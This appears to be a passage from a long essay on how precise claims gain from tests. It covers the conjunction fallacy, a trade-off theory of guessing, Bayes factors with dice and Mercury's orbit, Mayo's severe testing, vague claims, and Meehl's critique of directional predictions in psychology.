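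Rewording the question and offering a bet both reduced errors, so misreading may explain some of them, but more than half of the undergraduates still answered incorrectly. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge probability by resemblance. The description of Linda resembles a feminist much more than a bank teller, so adding "feminist" improves the match.

The effect also appears in forecasts of events. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some students how probable it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. They asked others about an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood. Professional forecasters made the same kind of error. One group gave a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union a probability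 of 0.14%, while another gave 0.47% to the same break together with a Russian invasion of Poland.

The detailed scenarios are easier to refute under Popper's subclass rule, yet the added detail made them seem more likely to be true. A storyteller can therefore gain credibility, at least until someone checks the story, by adding details that make it easier to refute.

People do better when they think about numbers of cases. When students were asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When students were asked how many of 100 men were in each group, 25% did so, and only 11% did so when they also estimated how many men were over 55.

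Tversky and Kahneman considered whether people were trading probability for information. They pointed out that "inflation will be 6% to 9%" may be a more valuable forecast than "3% to 12%", although it is less likely to come true. Similarly, someone who dimly sees an animal in the dark does well to call it a dog, because "beagle" would be rash and "animal" too cautious. They saw the same trade-off in science, where "a hypothesis must risk refutation to be valuable" but loses value if refutation is nearly certain. Still, they doubted that this fully explained the Linda answers, because they had asked for probabilities and people made the same error in numerical estimates and bets.

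### Guessing as a trade

Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, revived the idea and gave it a formula. Their main example is Latif, who must choose between four law schools. Of past applicants with the same choice, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to NYU. If someone asks where Latif will go, "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both natural guesses. "Not Yale" is a strange guess, although at 62% it is much more probable than "Yale".

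On their account, a false guess is worth nothing, and a true guess is worth more if it rules out a larger share of the possible answers:

expected value = probability × J^(share of answers ruled out)

The number J, which is at least 1, says how much the guesser cares about being informative.

| Guess | Probability | Share ruled out | Value if J = 1 | Value if J = 5 | Value if J = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
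| Yale | 38% | 3/4 | 0.38 | 1.27 | **2.45** |
| Yale or Harvard | 68% | 1/2 | 0.68 | **1.52** | 2.36 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 88% | 1/4 | 0.88 | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| One of the four | 100% | 0 | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Not Yale | 62% | 1/4 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 1.15 |

Someone with a J of 1 cares only about being right and gives an answer that rules nothing out. As J grows, the best guess becomes narrower. "Not Yale" is never the best guess, because "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" rules out just as much and is more likely to be true.

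The theory has potential falsifiers, because no value of its free parameter J makes "Harvard" or "not Yale" the best guess. A critic could still complain that each of the first four guesses is best for some value of J. Other philosophers accept the trade-off but dispute the formula. Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, argues that it breaks some plausible rules for good guesses, and Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, offer a simpler account.

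Dorst and Mandelkern apply the formula to Linda by supposing that people are considering two questions at once, whether she is a bank teller and whether she is a feminist, which together have four possible answers. "Bank teller" rules out two of them and "feminist bank teller" rules out three. If there is an 80% chance that Linda is a feminist given that she is a bank teller, the more detailed claim has the higher expected value whenever J is above 2.44. By comparison, "Yale" has a higher expected value than "Yale or Harvard" only when J is above 10.25, so people can commit the fallacy even if they value information quite modestly.

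The account also predicts that people will make the error more often when the added detail is more probable. Tentori and Crupi found this in a 2012 experiment about a man, Mark, who held some of the 100 tickets in a lottery. When he held more tickets, more participants rated "Mark is a scientist and will win the lottery" as more probable than "Mark is a scientist".

One objection is that Tversky and Kahneman asked for probabilities, not guesses. Dorst and Mandelkern reply that people guess all the time and seldom need to separate a good guess from a probable one. In everyday speech, "What's most likely?" is usually a request for a guess. This is a reasonable defence of people who were asked what was probable. It is a much weaker defence of people who were offered bets, since a bet on "feminist bank teller" pays out only when a bet on "bank teller" would too. The theory may explain why people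 are tempted to prefer the first bet, but preferring it is still a mistake.

Quillien and colleagues tested the formula using boxes of 12 coloured balls, with mixed results. When participants rated ready-made guesses about which colour would come out, their average ratings followed probability, and the formula fitted best with J at 1, meaning no preference for information. But when participants composed their own guesses, naming all four colours was the most common guess only when the colours were equally frequent, even though it was certain to be right.

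One box held five balls of one colour, three each of two others and one of the fourth. The formula predicted that most people would name two colours, but Quillien (2025) reports in *Experimenting With Guesses* that they mostly named one or three. The formula can accommodate this if hardly anyone's J lies between about 3.6 and 6.6, where two colours would be the best guess, but nothing in the theory explains such a gap. Quillien's explanation is that a guess summarises the speaker's whole distribution of probabilities. If red is the most common colour and blue and yellow are tied, "red or blue" would wrongly suggest that blue is more common than yellow. The trade-off formula still fitted more individual participants than his own model did, partly because some people always named a single colour.

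Both theories offer an explanation for a well-known flaw in people's estimates. When Yaniv and Foster asked participants for intervals that they were 95% sure contained the answer, only about 45% of the intervals did. The usual explanation is overconfidence. Dorst and Mandelkern think this conclusion is too hasty, because people who are trying to be informative will give narrower intervals than the instructions call for. Quillien and colleagues add that listeners may expect this, since their participants treated intervals as if they had roughly a 50% chance of containing the truth.

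For the tree, with an error of 5 feet, a 95% interval is about ±10 feet and a 50% interval is about ±3.4 feet. An observer who says "95% sure, 22 to 28 feet" may be giving a roughly 50% interval and labeling it 95%. But an observer who wrongly believed that the error was only 1.7 feet would say the same thing, and we cannot distinguish the two cases from the hit rate alone. In either case, a listener who takes the label literally will expect such claims to fail one time in twenty, but they fail about half the time.

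## How much does a precise claim gain when it passes a test?

Someone picks one of three fair dice, with 6, 12 and 60 sides, rolls it out of sight and announces a 5. All three dice can show a 5, so the roll rules none of them out, but most people would now bet on the six-sided die. *Ockham's Razor with Polyhedral Dice*, a post on a statistics blog, uses this game to explain why they are right.

A six-sided die shows a 5 one time in 6, and a 60-sided die one time in 60. The probability that a hypothesis gives to the observed data is its likelihood, and the ratio of two hypotheses' likelihoods is a Bayes factor. Here the Bayes factor is ten to one in favour of six sides over 60. By Bayes's rule, the data multiply the odds between the two hypotheses by this factor:

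odds after the data = odds before the data × Bayes factor

The rule follows from the usual form of Bayes's theorem, in which the probability of a hypothesis H given data D is P(H) × P(D given H) ÷ P(D). If we divide this expression for one hypothesis by the same expression for another, P(D) cancels and the odds form remains.

### One unit of probability

Suppose each die was equally likely at the start.

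| Die | Before any roll | Likelihood of a 5 | After a roll of 5 | After three rolls, all 6 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 sides | 33.3% | 1/6 | 62.5% | 88.8% |
| 12 sides | 33.3% | 1/12 | 31.3% | 11.1% |
| 60 sides | 33.3% | 1/60 | 6.3% | 0.1% |

The six-sided die comes out ahead because the probabilities of all possible results must add up to 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* compares probability to a lump of clay that we have to distribute over the possible outcomes. Putting more clay on one outcome leaves less for the others, so a hypothesis that allows more outcomes must, on average, give less to each.

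A roll of 7 refutes the six-sided hypothesis by reducing its likelihood to zero, and no later run of low numbers can restore it. If the die has 60 sides, nine rolls in ten will be above 6 and refute the hypothesis. A roll of 6 or lower favours the six-sided hypothesis tenfold because a 60-sided die would roll that low only a tenth of the time. Harold Jeffreys gave the general result in the 1930s. If one law confines the data to a narrow range ε and its rival spreads them evenly over a wider range E that includes ε, a result inside the narrow range favours the narrow law by a factor of E/ε.

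A precise claim can gain far more than a vague one when both pass. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) repeats an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. One forecaster predicts rain on three days next month, and another predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. A month of 30 days has 4,060 possible sets of three rainy days. If the first forecaster considers them equally likely and it rains on exactly the days the second one named, both forecasts were correct, but the result favours the second by 4,060 to one.

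*Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (Jefferys and Berger, 1992) explains how publishers of mathematical tables used this effect to catch plagiarists. When a calculated value ended in 5, the compiler could round it up or down without harm, so they chose at random. If a table had 100 such values, an independent compiler would match all the roundings with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰, while a copyist would certainly match them. A complete match would therefore change the mind of even a judge who initially thought plagiarism a million times less likely than honest work.

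Most scientific hypotheses do not exclude results as cleanly as a claim about a die roll does. Yudkowsky imagines an experiment whose result is a whole number from 0 to 99. A precise theory gives 90% probability to 51, and a looser one gives 90% to the fifties, or 9% to each number. The precise theory gains only if the result is 51, which favours it by ten to one. A result of 52 favours the looser theory by about 90 to one, because the precise theory has only 10% left to divide among the 99 other numbers. After the results 52, 51 and 58, the looser theory is ahead by about 800 to one.

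### The orbit of Mercury

The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun, its perihelion, shifts a little with each orbit. The pull of the other planets accounts for most of this shift, but astronomers already knew that Newton's theory left about 43 arcseconds per century unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Einstein's general theory of relativity of 1915 predicted 42.9, with no quantity he could have adjusted to get that figure. Newton's defenders had several possible repairs, including an unseen planet. Simon Newcomb had suggested in 1895 that gravity might weaken with distance raised to the power 2 + ε instead of 2, with ε chosen to fit Mercury.

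Jefferys and Berger compare the two explanations as an observer in the early 1920s might have. They take their measurement from Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who rejected relativity. He gave the unexplained motion as 41.6 ± 1.4 arcseconds per century, and they interpret his margin as a standard deviation of about 2.0.

For a quantity that varies continuously, the likelihood is the height of a probability curve at the measured value. If general relativity is true, measurements should form a bell curve around 42.9 with a standard deviation of 2.0. Its height at 41.6 is

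1/(2.0 × √(2π)) × exp(−(41.6 − 42.9)²/(2 × 2.0²)) ≈ 0.16

The adjustable Newtonian law has no single prediction, so Jefferys and Berger had to decide how plausible each possible motion was before anyone looked at Mercury. They reasoned that small departures from Newton were more plausible than large ones and that the motion could go either way. An effect of more than 100 arcseconds would also have shown up in the orbits of Venus, the earth and Mars. They therefore used a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 50. Measurement error widens it slightly, to √(50² + 2²), or 50.04, and its height at 41.6 is

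1/(50.04 × √(2π)) × exp(−41.6²/(2 × 50.04²)) ≈ 0.0056

Dividing the unrounded heights gives a Bayes factor of 28.6 in favour of general relativity. Both theories are compatible with the measurement, but most of the adjustable law's probability was on motions that did not occur. Poor had published the measurement in a paper against relativity.

The weak point is the choice of 50. The same formula shows what happens with other values:

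| Assumed spread of the adjustable law (standard deviation, arcseconds) | Bayes factor for general relativity |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 17,000 |
| 20 | 69 |
| 42 | 27.8 |
| 50 | 28.6 |
| 100 | 44 |
| 500 | 203 |

If the spread is too narrow, the measurement lies far out in the tail of the curve, and if it is too wide, the curve is low everywhere. Even by choosing the spread after seeing the measurement, a Newtonian cannot get the factor below 27.8. Jefferys and Berger also replace the bell curve with any distribution that is symmetrical around zero and never rises with distance from zero, and the factor is still at least about 15. The distribution that comes closest to this limit is flat from about −46 to +46 and zero beyond.

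A Newtonian with a good reason to expect only a forward motion could spread the probability from 0 to 46, which would reduce the factor in favour of general relativity to about 7.5. If ε could be set after the measurement, so that the law gave exactly 41.6, the Newtonian theory would be favoured by 1.2 to one. The size of the gain therefore depends on spreading the adjustable theory's probability over all the values its defenders would have accepted. How wide that spread should be is partly a matter of judgement, although no reasonable spread reverses the result.

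The gain also depends on how precise the measurement is. If Poor's error had been 20 arcseconds instead of 2, the factor would have been only 3.6, because it is hard to distinguish a sharp prediction from a loose one with such a crude instrument.

How confident a Bayes factor should leave someone depends on how confident they were before the test. *Ockham's Razor* (2012), a blog post that reworks the calculation, shows that someone who began with even odds between general relativity and the adjustable Newtonian law should end up 96.6% confident in general relativity, and someone who began at 10% should end up at 76%. By the same arithmetic, someone who began below about 3.4% would still think the Newtonian law more likely.

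### How can the less probable theory be preferable?

Popper preferred theories with more content, which have a lower logical probability. Jefferys and Berger also prefer the sharper theory, but their reason is that the data make it the more probable one. These positions are compatible because a claim's probability before a test is different from what the test adds to it.

If a claim guarantees a result and that result occurs, Bayes's theorem divides the claim's probability by the probability that the result had beforehand. A claim with a probability of 5% that guarantees a result with a 10% chance of happening rises to 50% if it passes and drops to zero if it fails. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average 5%. Precision does not make a claim more probable on average, but it makes the test more decisive. *Ockham's Razor with Polyhedral Dice* quotes a passage in which Jeffreys conceded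 that very accurate predictions are more likely to fail, "but in compensation they tell us much more if they are found right".

Before the roll, the claim that the die has six sides had a probability of 33.3%, and the claim that it has at most 12 sides had 66.7%. A roll of 5 raises them to 62.5% and 93.8%. The more precise claim gains more in proportion, but no evidence can make it the more probable of the two, because it entails the other. The roll can put "six sides" ahead of "60 sides", since neither claim entails the other.

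Bayes's rule therefore explains why a scientist should come to believe general relativity rather than the adjustable law, but not why anyone would rather assert "42.9 arcseconds" than "between 0 and 100 arcseconds", which is always more probable. To explain that preference, we must also assume that people value being informative, as Dorst and Mandelkern do in their theory of guessing.

A single success may also only make up for a precise claim's lower starting probability. In Yudkowsky's example there are a hundred precise theories, one for each number, and ten loose ones, one for each set of ten. If the truth is equally likely to be of either type, each precise theory starts with a tenth of the probability of each loose one. A result of 51 makes "always 51" as probable as "somewhere in the fifties", and only a second 51 makes it more probable. Einstein's figure deserved more initial confidence,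 because he derived it from a theory that he had other reasons to propose. If someone had listed every possible motion as a separate law of nature, the entry for 42.9 would have deserved very little initial confidence.

Popper would have rejected part of this, because he thought that a universal law has a probability of zero in an infinite universe, and zero multiplied by any Bayes factor is still zero. Jeffreys avoided the problem by giving exact laws a probability above zero before any testing. Without a step like this, evidence can favour one law over another but can never make either probable.

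### Severe testing

The philosopher Deborah Mayo wants to know how thoroughly a claim was tested for faults, and she thinks a Bayes factor does not measure this. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) sets two conditions for data to support a hypothesis. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and it must be very probable that the hypothesis would have done worse on the test if it were false.

Her standard example is a body of water whose temperature should not exceed 150 degrees Fahrenheit. A hundred readings have an average of 152, and the standard error of this average is 1 degree. If the true temperature were 150 or lower, the average would have come out below 152 at least 98% of the time, so the claim that the water is over 150 degrees has passed a severe test. The same readings give weaker support to more demanding claims:

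| Claim about the true temperature | Severity |
|---|---|
| over 150 degrees | 0.98 |
| over 151 degrees | 0.84 |
| over 152 degrees | 0.50 |
| over 153 degrees | 0.16 |

Each claim in the table entails the ones above it, so the lower claims are more informative but have less support. Duhem's trade-off between precision and certainty therefore also appears in an account that assigns no probabilities to hypotheses.

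The two approaches agree in the dice example. Suppose a die has either six or 12 sides, and five rolls in a row are 6 or less. A 12-sided die would do this one time in 32, so the six-sided hypothesis has passed with a severity of about 97%, and the Bayes factor in its favour is 32. *Error and Inference* (2011), a review of an earlier book on Mayo's philosophy, finds no reason why a significance test should meet her conditions if a Bayes factor does not.

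Mayo argues that, in harder cases, a hypothesis can gain a large Bayes factor without being well tested. One white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it gives the hypothesis "90% of swans are white" an infinite Bayes factor against that rival. Yet one swan hardly tests whether the figure is 90%, 60% or 30%. A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses, and the better one may still be poor. Similarly, the Mercury calculation shows that general relativity did much better than one adjustable law, but any other theory with a fixed prediction near 42 would have done equally well. Mayo describes how physicists dealt with this problem when they measured the bending of starlight during eclipses. They had to rule out many explanations that would have saved Newton's theory, some of which fitted the data better than Einstein's prediction.

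She also objects that Bayes factors ignore how a hypothesis was found. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a researcher looks for a benefit in 20 independent groups of patients, each with a 5% chance of showing a misleading one. The chance that at least one group will show a benefit is 64%. A claim about the group that happened to do well has not passed a severe test, but its Bayes factor is the same as if the researcher had named the group in advance.

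Bayesians can reply that such a claim deserves a low probability to start with. Yudkowsky considers ten coin tosses and the hypothesis that somebody fixed the coin to land in exactly the order that occurred. The tosses are 1,024 times as likely under this hypothesis as they are with a fair coin. But anyone who gave a 1% probability to some kind of fixing had to divide it among 1,024 possible orders, so the probability that the coin is fixed stays at 1%. If the next ten tosses repeat the order exactly, fixing becomes about ten times more likely than chance. Mayo thinks this reply misidentifies the fault. The drug claim may have been quite believable, but the search would probably have found something whether or not the drug worked. In practice, both remedies require knowing how many groups the researcher searched, which a published Bayes factor does not include.

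The averaging that helped general relativity can also protect a precise claim from evidence against it. Suppose Poor had measured 47.5 arcseconds, which is 2.3 standard deviations from Einstein's figure. If general relativity were true, an error at least that large would occur only about 2% of the time, and many scientists would count this as evidence against the theory. The Bayes factor would still favour general relativity by 2.8 to one if the adjustable law has a spread of 50, and by 18 to one if the spread is 500. Statisticians call this kind of conflict the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. A Bayesian can fairly answer that the adjustable law predicted 47.5 even less well, but making a rival vaguer should not rescue a theory from its own errors. A rival that had predicted 47 would have beaten general relativity by nearly 14 to one.

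Van Dongen and colleagues criticise Mayo's conditions for severity because they do not require a claim to make specific predictions, which was central for Popper. They propose to measure a test's severity by how strong a Bayes factor we can expect from it. Mayo replies that a hypothesis is risky only in relation to a particular test. Her account is better at detecting a test that a false claim would have passed easily. The Bayesian account is better at explaining why Einstein's exact figure impressed people more than a range would have, since severity supports claims like "more than 38 arcseconds" and never an exact value.

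### What if a claim has no likelihood?

Both accounts require the probability of the data if a claim is true. "The comet will be back soon" assigns no probability to a return next year or to one in eight years. Without such probabilities there is no likelihood and no Bayes factor, so the argument that precise claims gain more than vague ones cannot be made.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a broad version of this objection in a forum essay, *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024). Bayesians assign probabilities to propositions that are either true or false, and Ngo thinks that most claims in ordinary language are neither. In the discussion below the essay, he imagines a friend who says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. If the friend never considered descendants who have engineered themselves into another species, or people in frozen storage awaiting revival, Ngo argues that no fact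 settles whether they count as humanity. He concludes that Bayes's rule suits a special case, in which we have already listed the hypotheses and exactly one of them is exactly true. He would prefer degrees of truth, but he admits that nobody has managed to define them.

The usual reply is to average over the ways of making the claim precise. Suppose "soon" could mean within one, five or ten years, and each reading makes all the years it allows equally likely. If the readings have equal weight, the probability of a return in the first year is (1 + 1/5 + 1/10)/3, or 0.43. A return in that year would favor an astronomer who had predicted it exactly over the soothsayer by a factor of 2.3. Égré's curve for "tall" is an average of the same kind.

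This works, but somebody has to supply the weights, and the answer depends on them:

| Weights for one, five and ten years | Probability of a return in the first year | Astronomer's gain over "soon" |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| equal | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.20 | 5.0 |

The result also depends on which readings of "soon" we list. A return in the twelfth year refutes "soon" on all three readings, but a defender can avoid refutation by adding "within fifty years" to the list. The soothsayer's words don't determine these choices. A likelihood calculated for "soon" therefore tests our own model of what the soothsayer might have meant, and the soothsayer can reject that model.

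One commenter on Ngo's essay defends the averaging by treating the meaning of a sentence as an unknown quantity in the listener's model of the world. The listener can remain uncertain about it even after learning every physical fact. The commenter compares it with the temperature of an ideal gas, which remains slightly uncertain in a Bayesian model even if we know the speed of every particle. The mathematics allows this. But if we know a man's exact height and nothing could ever settle whether "he is tall" is true of him, a 60% probability that it is true is not a forecast, because no result could show that the figure was wrong.

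Yudkowsky suggests another way to obtain the numbers. We could list every possible result, ask the person who made the claim how well each one fits, and scale the answers so that they add up to 1. He thinks this is possible in principle but hopeless in practice, though it does explain what goes wrong when every result fits. He cites the priest Friedrich Spee, who described in 1631 how witch-hunters took both fear and calm in an accused woman as proof of guilt. If fear and calm fit guilt equally well, each gets a probability of one half after scaling. If innocent women are also as likely to show fear as calm, the Bayes factor is exactly 1, and the woman's reaction is no evidence either way.

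Other commenters recommend asking the speaker to replace the vague words. The reworded claim has a usable likelihood, but it is a different claim, and the speaker has to be available and willing to answer. Another commenter points out that Bayes's rule also needs an agreed list of possibilities, which most disputes lack. The organisation Rootclaim tried to supply one for a debate about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. The attempt took a lot of preparation and, according to the commenter, mainly showed how much the conclusion depended on the starting assumptions.

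A theory can gain from tests without giving a likelihood for every possible result, as long as it gives clear answers to some questions. Suppose it cannot predict any quantity but gets yes-or-no questions right 80% of the time, and its supporters state that confidence in advance. After 50 questions with 40 correct answers, the results favor it over coin-flipping by about 15,000 to one. Yudkowsky's example is Darwin's theory of evolution, which made almost no numerical predictions in the 19th century but seemed to require that the earth was hundreds of millions of years old. Physicists calculated that the sun could not have burned for more than about 40 million years, and Lord Kelvin thought this disproved evolution by natural selection. Their calculation was far more precise than anything biologists could offer, but it left out nuclear reactions, which nobody had yet discovered.

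## What happens when a theory predicts only the direction of an effect?

A theory may predict the direction of an effect but not its size. A psychologist might predict that hungry people name colours faster than people who have just eaten, without saying how much faster. Directional predictions like this are imprecise because they allow every result on one side of zero.

In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, Meehl (1967) observed that better instruments and larger samples make a theory's test harder to pass in physics but easier to pass in much of psychology, where theories often predict only the direction of an effect. A psychologist who improves an experiment therefore ends up with a weaker test. The reason is the way psychologists usually test their predictions.

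### The null hypothesis and statistical power

Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, illustrate the usual tests with a school district that wants to know whether a reading app helps children. The district picks half its pupils at random to use the app for a term, then gives all the pupils the same reading test. It measures the difference between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations, where a difference of 0.2 counts as small. Suppose a psychologist's theory of how children learn to read implies that the app will raise scores.

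Even if the app is useless, the two averages will not be identical, because one group will happen to include more good readers. The psychologist hopes to reject the null hypothesis, which is that the app makes no difference. With 100 pupils in each group, luck alone would put the app group ahead by 0.23 or more only 5% of the time. By convention, a lead that large is "statistically significant", and the psychologist can reject the null hypothesis.

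The 5% limit controls the risk of reporting a gain when there is none, but a study can also miss a real gain. A test's power is the probability that it will detect a real effect of a given size. If the app raises scores by 0.15, a study with 100 pupils in each group has a power of only 28%, while one with 1,000 in each group has a power of 96%. Mayo writes in *Heads I win, tails you lose* that a failed test need not count against a theory if it had little chance of detecting the effect.

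Larger studies have more power because chance differences between the groups shrink, so a smaller lead is enough to reject the null hypothesis. The required lead falls from 0.23 with 100 pupils in each group to 0.07 with 1,000 and 0.02 with 10,000. Researchers can also lower it by measuring more accurately or removing other sources of variation.

### Why the true difference is almost never zero

Meehl argued that in psychology the null hypothesis is almost always false. One of his examples uses two seemingly unrelated things, a father's religion and how fast his child names colours. Religion is related to social class, which is related to vocabulary and to how much children want to please their teachers. Children who attend more ceremonial churches may also pay more attention to colour. Two religious groups would name colours at exactly the same speed only if all these influences were equal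 or cancelled out perfectly.

Meehl also had data from a survey of more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors, which he was analysing with his colleague David Lykken. They compared 45 miscellaneous variables, including birth order, religious preference, club membership and interest in woodworking. Of the 990 possible pairs, 91% had a statistically significant relationship. If none of the variables had been related, only about 50 pairs would have been significant at the 5% level.

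In a sample of that size, a correlation of 0.01 is significant, where 1 is a perfect relationship. Many of the relationships may therefore have been tiny, but Meehl only needed them to differ from zero. Small effects are often significant even in smaller samples of 400 or more, according to *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks*.

A survey compares people who already differ in many ways, but the school district assigns pupils at random, so the two groups are alike on average. Meehl admitted that his argument was less convincing for true experiments, but he thought it still held. He doubted that any noticeable treatment has *exactly* no effect. For example, people remember a list of nonsense syllables better if they smell peppermint both when learning it and when recalling it, and they solve problems slightly worse in a messy room. In *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific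 Optimism*, van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026) agree that effects are rarely exactly zero. They add that participants' expectations or dropout would produce a small difference even if the treatment did nothing.

### Theories and experiments from two urns

Meehl then asked how often a worthless theory would succeed. He imagined drawing a theory at random from an urn of all possible theories about some part of psychology, and an experiment from an urn of all possible experiments. The theory therefore has no connection with the experiment. We also decide at random which group to call experimental, and count the theory as successful if that group scores higher. Since the groups always differ, the theory succeeds half the time.

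With perfect power, a worthless theory that predicts only the direction of an effect succeeds half the time. Weaker experiments miss some of the differences that happen to lie in the predicted direction, so its success rate is lower but rises towards one half as power increases. Meehl compared such a success with that of a meteorological theory that correctly predicts rain on 17 April, when it rains on half the days in April. He thought that real theories would do at least as well as a worthless one, since even his grandmother's ideas about people had some truth in them.

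In physics, researchers test the theory's prediction as the null hypothesis. Einstein predicted that the sun would bend starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, and physicists asked whether their measurements differed from that figure by more than the likely error. A more accurate measurement narrows the range of acceptable values, so a worthless theory's prediction is less likely to fall within it.

The table shows both effects in experiments like the school district's. Its figures are based on the assumptions that true differences follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that a worthless theory's predicted direction or number is drawn at random from that curve. A point prediction passes if it lies within the 95% interval around the measured difference.

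| Pupils in each group | Worthless directional prediction passes | Worthless point prediction passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 45% | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 50% | 0.8% |

With 100 pupils in each group, the point prediction passes more easily than the directional one. The experiment is so imprecise that most predicted values would be compatible with its result, and the theory passes because the result does not refute it.

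Swoyer and Monson (1975), in *Theory Confirmation in Psychology*, make the same comparison with an invented theory that mothers who drink more prune juice have more sons. One psychologist predicts only that these families will have a higher percentage of boys, and another predicts a difference of 25 percentage points. If a small study finds a difference of exactly 25 points, the 95% interval might run from −50 to 100, which excludes very little. With 100 times as many families it runs from 17.5 to 32.5, and with 10,000 times as many from 24.25 to 25.75. Only a numerical prediction very close to 25 is consistent with the largest study, but any theory that predicts more boys will succeed, whatever its explanation.

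Swoyer and Monson were defending Meehl against Herbert Keuth, who had objected in 1973 that a test with a 5% error rate cannot accept a false hypothesis half the time. Keuth's objection is true but does not affect Meehl's argument, because "The app raises scores" can be true even if the theory that predicted it is false. The 5% rate applies to errors about whether the app raises scores, not to errors about the theory, which was Meehl's concern.

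Many researchers predict only that there will be a difference, without predicting its direction. *The ultimate issue error in scientific inference* (2024) notes the extensive use of two-tailed tests in biology and the social sciences, which count a difference in either direction. If the true difference is never exactly zero, a theory that makes only this prediction will always succeed in a large enough study.

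### What is one success worth?

In a test with perfect power, a theory that always gets the direction right would pass every time, and a worthless one would pass half the time. A single success therefore only doubles the odds in favour of the theory (a Bayes factor of two). A correct point prediction passes 95% of the time, so with 10,000 pupils in each group, a success favours it over a worthless one by about 12 to one.

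Meehl also claimed that a directional success becomes weaker evidence as precision improves, but this depends on how large an effect the theory leads us to expect. If the theory's effects are no larger than the usual background differences, a success favours it by about two to one, whether each group has 100 pupils or a million. If the theory instead implies a gain of about 0.6, three times the standard deviation of the background differences, a significant result with 100 pupils in each group favours it by nearly six to one, because small background differences seldom produce a significant result. With 10,000 pupils the factor falls to about 2.2, because almost any gain is then significant.

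Even then, the larger study is at least as informative, because it would show whether the gain was near 0.6 or near 0.05. That evidence is lost only if the researchers ignore the size and report only that the app group did better. Swoyer and Monson similarly advise looking for large differences, because fewer rival explanations can account for them. If the experimenter's bright tie makes people slightly anxious, it could explain a small difference between two groups but probably not a large one.

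A directional claim can also be clearly refuted. If the app lowers scores by 0.2 standard deviations, a study with 10,000 pupils in each group will measure a loss about 14 times its standard error, which is too large to attribute to chance. More power makes a directional claim more likely to pass if it is true and more likely to fail if it is false. A worthless theory has even odds of passing only because its predicted direction is right half the time.

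Contrary findings undermined one directional claim in social psychology. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, Meehl (1978) recalls the "risky shift" theory, which held that groups take more risks than individuals. In 1973 Dorwin Cartwright reviewed 196 papers on it from the 1960s and concluded that they cast serious doubt on the claim. Meehl thought this was unusual in the "soft" areas of psychology, such as personality and social psychology, where people simply lost interest in most theories.

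van Zwet and colleagues are more optimistic about such research. They collected results from about 180,000 studies in medicine, economics, psychology and other fields, and corrected for the tendency of journals to publish significant results. They found that the direction of a significant effect is usually correct, although an exact repetition of the study will often fail to reach significance. This is good news for anyone deciding whether to use an app. It is much less helpful to the psychologist with the theory, because a worthless theory would also have predicted the correct direction half the time.

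### How large an effect is good enough?

Serlin and Lapsley (1985), in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, proposed a "good-enough principle", which requires a researcher who predicts a gain to say before the experiment how large a gain would be good enough. If the threshold is 0.2, a gain of 0.01 counts as a failure, however many pupils take part.

They argued that physicists need a tolerance too, because no theory is exactly right. A perfect experiment would reject every point prediction in physics and every null hypothesis in psychology. Physicists would have to count the result against their theory, while psychologists would count it as support. Everyone would know both outcomes before the experiment began.

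Serlin and Lapsley's first reply to the urns, that real researchers deduce their directions from theories and never assign them at random, misses the point, since Meehl used the urns to find the lowest success rate a theory could have by luck. Their second, better reply is that a theory with a random direction can never pass if the true effect is smaller than the tolerance. In the example above, requiring an effect of at least 0.2 reduces the worthless theory's success rate in a perfect experiment from 50% to 16%, and requiring at least 0.4 reduces it to 2%.

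How much the principle helps therefore depends on how large the background differences are, which researchers often do not know. A true theory can also fail the test, as when it implies a gain of 0.1 and the test requires 0.2. The right threshold depends on the question. Patra and Jha's school district chooses 0.2 because a smaller gain would not justify paying for licences and teachers' time. This is a good reason not to buy the app, but it has no bearing on whether a theory of reading is true.

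Serlin and Lapsley also changed the test for point predictions. Suppose a theory predicts an average of 10, and the researcher will accept anything within half a standard deviation. The null hypothesis is now that the true average lies outside this band, and the prediction passes only if the data reject it. In their example, 32 observations average 9.8. If the true average were half a standard deviation from 10, a result this close would occur less than 5% of the time, so the prediction passes. A crude experiment can't reject this null hypothesis, so poor measurement no longer helps a theory pass, as it helped the worthless point prediction with 100 pupils.

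Statisticians now call this an equivalence test when the band surrounds zero, and they use it to show that an effect is too small to matter. Suppose the school district tests the app with 5,000 pupils in each group and finds a gain of 0.05. The gain is statistically significant, so a directional prediction succeeds. But the 90% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.08, well below 0.2, so the equivalence test shows that the gain is too small to justify the cost. A minimum-effect test checks whether the gain is clearly above 0.2, and the app fails it.

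*Equivalence testing in pesticide risk assessment* (2026) evaluates the European Food Safety Authority's test, which compares a pesticide's effect with a fixed threshold of −10%. Under such a rule, a pesticide can cause detectable harm and still be acceptable if the harm is clearly smaller than the threshold.

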